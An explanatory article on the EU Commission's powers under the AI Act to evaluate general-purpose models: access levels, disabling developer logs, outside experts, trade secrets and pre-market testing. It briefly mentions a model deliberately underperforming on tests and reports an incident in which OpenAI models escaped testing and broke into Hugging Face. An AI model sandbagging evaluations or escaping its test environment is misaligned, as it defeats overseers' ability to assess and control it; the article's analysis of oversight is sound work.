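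A request for access must include its legal basis, purpose and reasons, a deadline, and the fines for refusing. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This dialogue is still optional, although BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted it to be compulsory because it might make access unnecessary.

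CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer and internet companies, argued that access should be a last resort. That matches the condition for access to check compliance, but investigations of systemic risk have no such condition, so the Office could ask for access at the start of one.

### What the Commission can ask for

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed rules. The right-hand column of this table is an inference from what each kind of access involves.

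| Access the regulation lists | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Programming interfaces | Whatever evaluators can infer from outputs |
| Internal access | Unreleased checkpoints and staff tools |
| Source code | The architecture, and perhaps the training method |
| Model weights | Exact width, depth and size, and enough to run a full copy |
| Hosting infrastructure | The number and type of processors |
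| Inspecting and modifying the system's state | Activations, and how the model reacts when testers change them |

The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and the regulation doesn't limit it to that. If a company's researchers can see raw reasoning traces, set a logit bias or use a version without safeguards, the Commission could request the same. BSA objected that this wording could cover any kind of internal access. It also wanted to delete the word "modify", because experts might alter a model that customers were using.

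Developers must ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. A developer would probably break this rule by setting a quota too low to finish the test or by secretly altering answers. The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and volume, which would prevent a developer from delaying replies to hide a model's depth. But unless the Commission had asked for logit bias, a developer could probably leave it off during a hacking test, which doesn't need it.

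The regulation limits this power. The Commission must specify the access it wants in a formal decision, the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and the developer has to open only the elements needed to achieve them. Testing whether a model can break into a network would therefore be a poor reason to demand the training code. There would be a stronger case for demanding the weights if the Commission suspected that the model deliberately underperforms on tests, because the model's text alone may not show it.

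### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require the developer to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported the rule in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), warning that a developer who could watch a test might adapt the model's behaviour to it. Disabling the logs also helps keep the test questions out of the developer's training data.

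Without logs, the developer can't see whether the queries fit a pattern of extraction or copying. BSA complained that developers could no longer verify that the Commission had used its access only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe argued that the rule conflicts with the Act's own requirement to keep the most capable models secure, and possibly with duties under other laws.

How much the developer loses depends on the method. Li's size test uses about 1,400 short factual questions, which a developer would struggle to recognise even with complete logs. NightVision's width estimate takes billions of requests, which the developer would probably notice from the server load even without logs. The rule matters most for collections of a few hundred thousand long answers, which are large enough to help train a copy but small enough to pass for a normal test. It would also make a leak harder to investigate,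 because the developer couldn't match the leaked text to a particular query.

Under the regulation, the Commission may switch off logging only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. It could, for example, let the developer record when testers connected but not what they asked. The regulation doesn't require the Commission to keep its own record in place of the developer's.

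BSA proposed a logging protocol that both sides would agree on, and CCIA Europe suggested controlled test environments that keep the logs. The industry's objection is weaker for query access than for weights or source code, since OpenAI has already agreed to keep no record of some private testers' prompts. But OpenAI chose those testers and could set its own terms.

### Experts and trade secrets

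The Commission may appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through ordinary public procurement. A link to an AI company doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with such a company, or has had a contract with one in the previous 12 months.

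Experts must declare their interests and commit to confidentiality and suitable security. The Act also requires them to protect the data they receive and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets or whose independence is in serious doubt. Developers can raise concerns about an expert but can't veto the appointment.

CCIA Europe warned that one expert could evaluate several competing companies and leak trade secrets between them. The Commission must now take earlier appointments into account, but may still appoint the same person. Uuk wanted to ban experts from working for AI developers for 12 months after an appointment, mainly to stop them writing favourable reports in the hope of a job. The regulation has no such ban. An expert who moved to a rival would still have to keep the developer's secrets, but might find it hard to forget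 them, as any tester might.

The Act's general confidentiality duty covers everything the Commission itself collects. If the Commission opens a case that could lead to a fine, the regulation adds rules on business secrets. A company may have to justify its claim to secrecy document by document. If the Commission rejects the claim, the company has a week to object. The Commission must then wait at least another week after notifying the company of its decision before it discloses anything.

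The developer facing a fine can see the evidence, but normally only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the unredacted file. Their access could expose another company's secrets if the file contains documents from a competitor or business customer. An outside expert who joins a company in the same market within three years of the investigation must report the move and give assurances about the documents, but the regulation doesn't forbid the move. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these experts.

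The Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings in writing before it imposes a fine. BSA asked for a right to an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, as in EU competition cases, but got neither. A developer can challenge the Commission's decision at the EU's Court of Justice, but winning there would not make a leaked secret confidential again.

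dig.watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes the draft, which makes it possible to see some of what changed after the consultation in April 2026.

| Issue | Request in the consultation | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | BSA: remove them | Still listed |
| Logging | BSA and CCIA Europe: drop the rule; Uuk: keep it | "Disable", where the draft had "disable and remove" |
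| Versions without safeguards | Uuk: include them explicitly | Not mentioned, though employee-level access could cover them |
| Experts' conflicts of interest | Uuk: compulsory declarations | Compulsory |
| Time to answer findings | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks | At least 21 days, up from 14 |
| Results | Uuk: publish a summary | No duty to publish |

The industry groups won some extra procedure, but the Commission kept nearly all the access it had proposed.

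### Models not yet on the market

It is doubtful whether the Commission can demand access to an ordinary model in the weeks before launch, when American and British testers get access. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Apollo Research points to another clause that exempts research, testing or development before that point from the Act.

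The Commission interprets its rules more broadly. It told Soares that developers must manage systemic risk from the main training run until the model is retired (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Stan also reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying in October, "We won't enforce in the testing phase".

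The official made an exception for a model that escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform with EU customers. The lawyer Barry Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat such an escape as putting the model into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

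A model can also legally count as being on the market without being on sale. Freshfields lists the Commission's examples, which include some models that a company uses only for its internal processes. In an example from Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, a financial company's own model would count if staff used it for advice that affects clients, but not if it only helped them write internal reports. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, applies the question to AI developers, since a model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. The Commission might therefore have a stronger claim to access a model that a developer uses in its business but never releases than one that is about to launch.

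### Whether the Commission has used the power

Published accounts up to early December 2026 describe requests for information but no evaluation under Article 92. The AI Office sent the first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They covered model security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the European Council to ensure full enforcement. They want evaluations to follow the information requests, then, if necessary, removal from the market and fines.

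The Commission has no duty to announce an evaluation, so one could be under way without the public knowing. The Commission's capacity is limited, though. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that would do the work had 36 staff in July. Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers.

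### The Code of Practice

Private evaluators can't use Article 92 unless the Commission appoints them. Their access depends partly on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

Under the Code, developers of models with systemic risk should give independent evaluators adequate free access to the most capable version on the market. This includes access to reasoning traces, if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers don't have to provide this access if they can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed. They can provide it through an API, on their own premises or on secure hardware, and BSA stresses that they don't have to hand over weights. They also promise not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission.

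An evaluator under the Code thus gets mainly query access, plus some outputs that ordinary customers don't see. Because this commitment covers models already on the market, the evaluator can't start looking for a tokenizer or training cutoff any earlier than customers can. The added exposure comes from the raw reasoning and the answers given without safeguards.

### Why inference matters less here

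The Commission has little need to infer a model's size from its answers. The Act requires developers to document the architecture and number of parameters, and the AI Office can demand those documents. With access to the weights, the Office could check those details without querying the model.

Evaluators could still use outputs to help check that the model behind an interface is the one described in the documents, or that its training data ends when the developer says it does. But query access threatens the developer's secrets much less than access to weights or code. Someone who took the weights would have the whole model and could retrain it for other purposes, while a large set of transcripts would support only a partial imitation. Even CCIA Europe wants interfaces to be the preferred method when documents are not enough.

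Query access may be more likely to cause a leak than inspection of the weights. The Commission could inspect weights on the developer's servers without taking a copy, whereas the answers to its queries would normally end up on the Commission's computers or those of its experts. If the developer had switched off its logs, it might not know what those answers contained.
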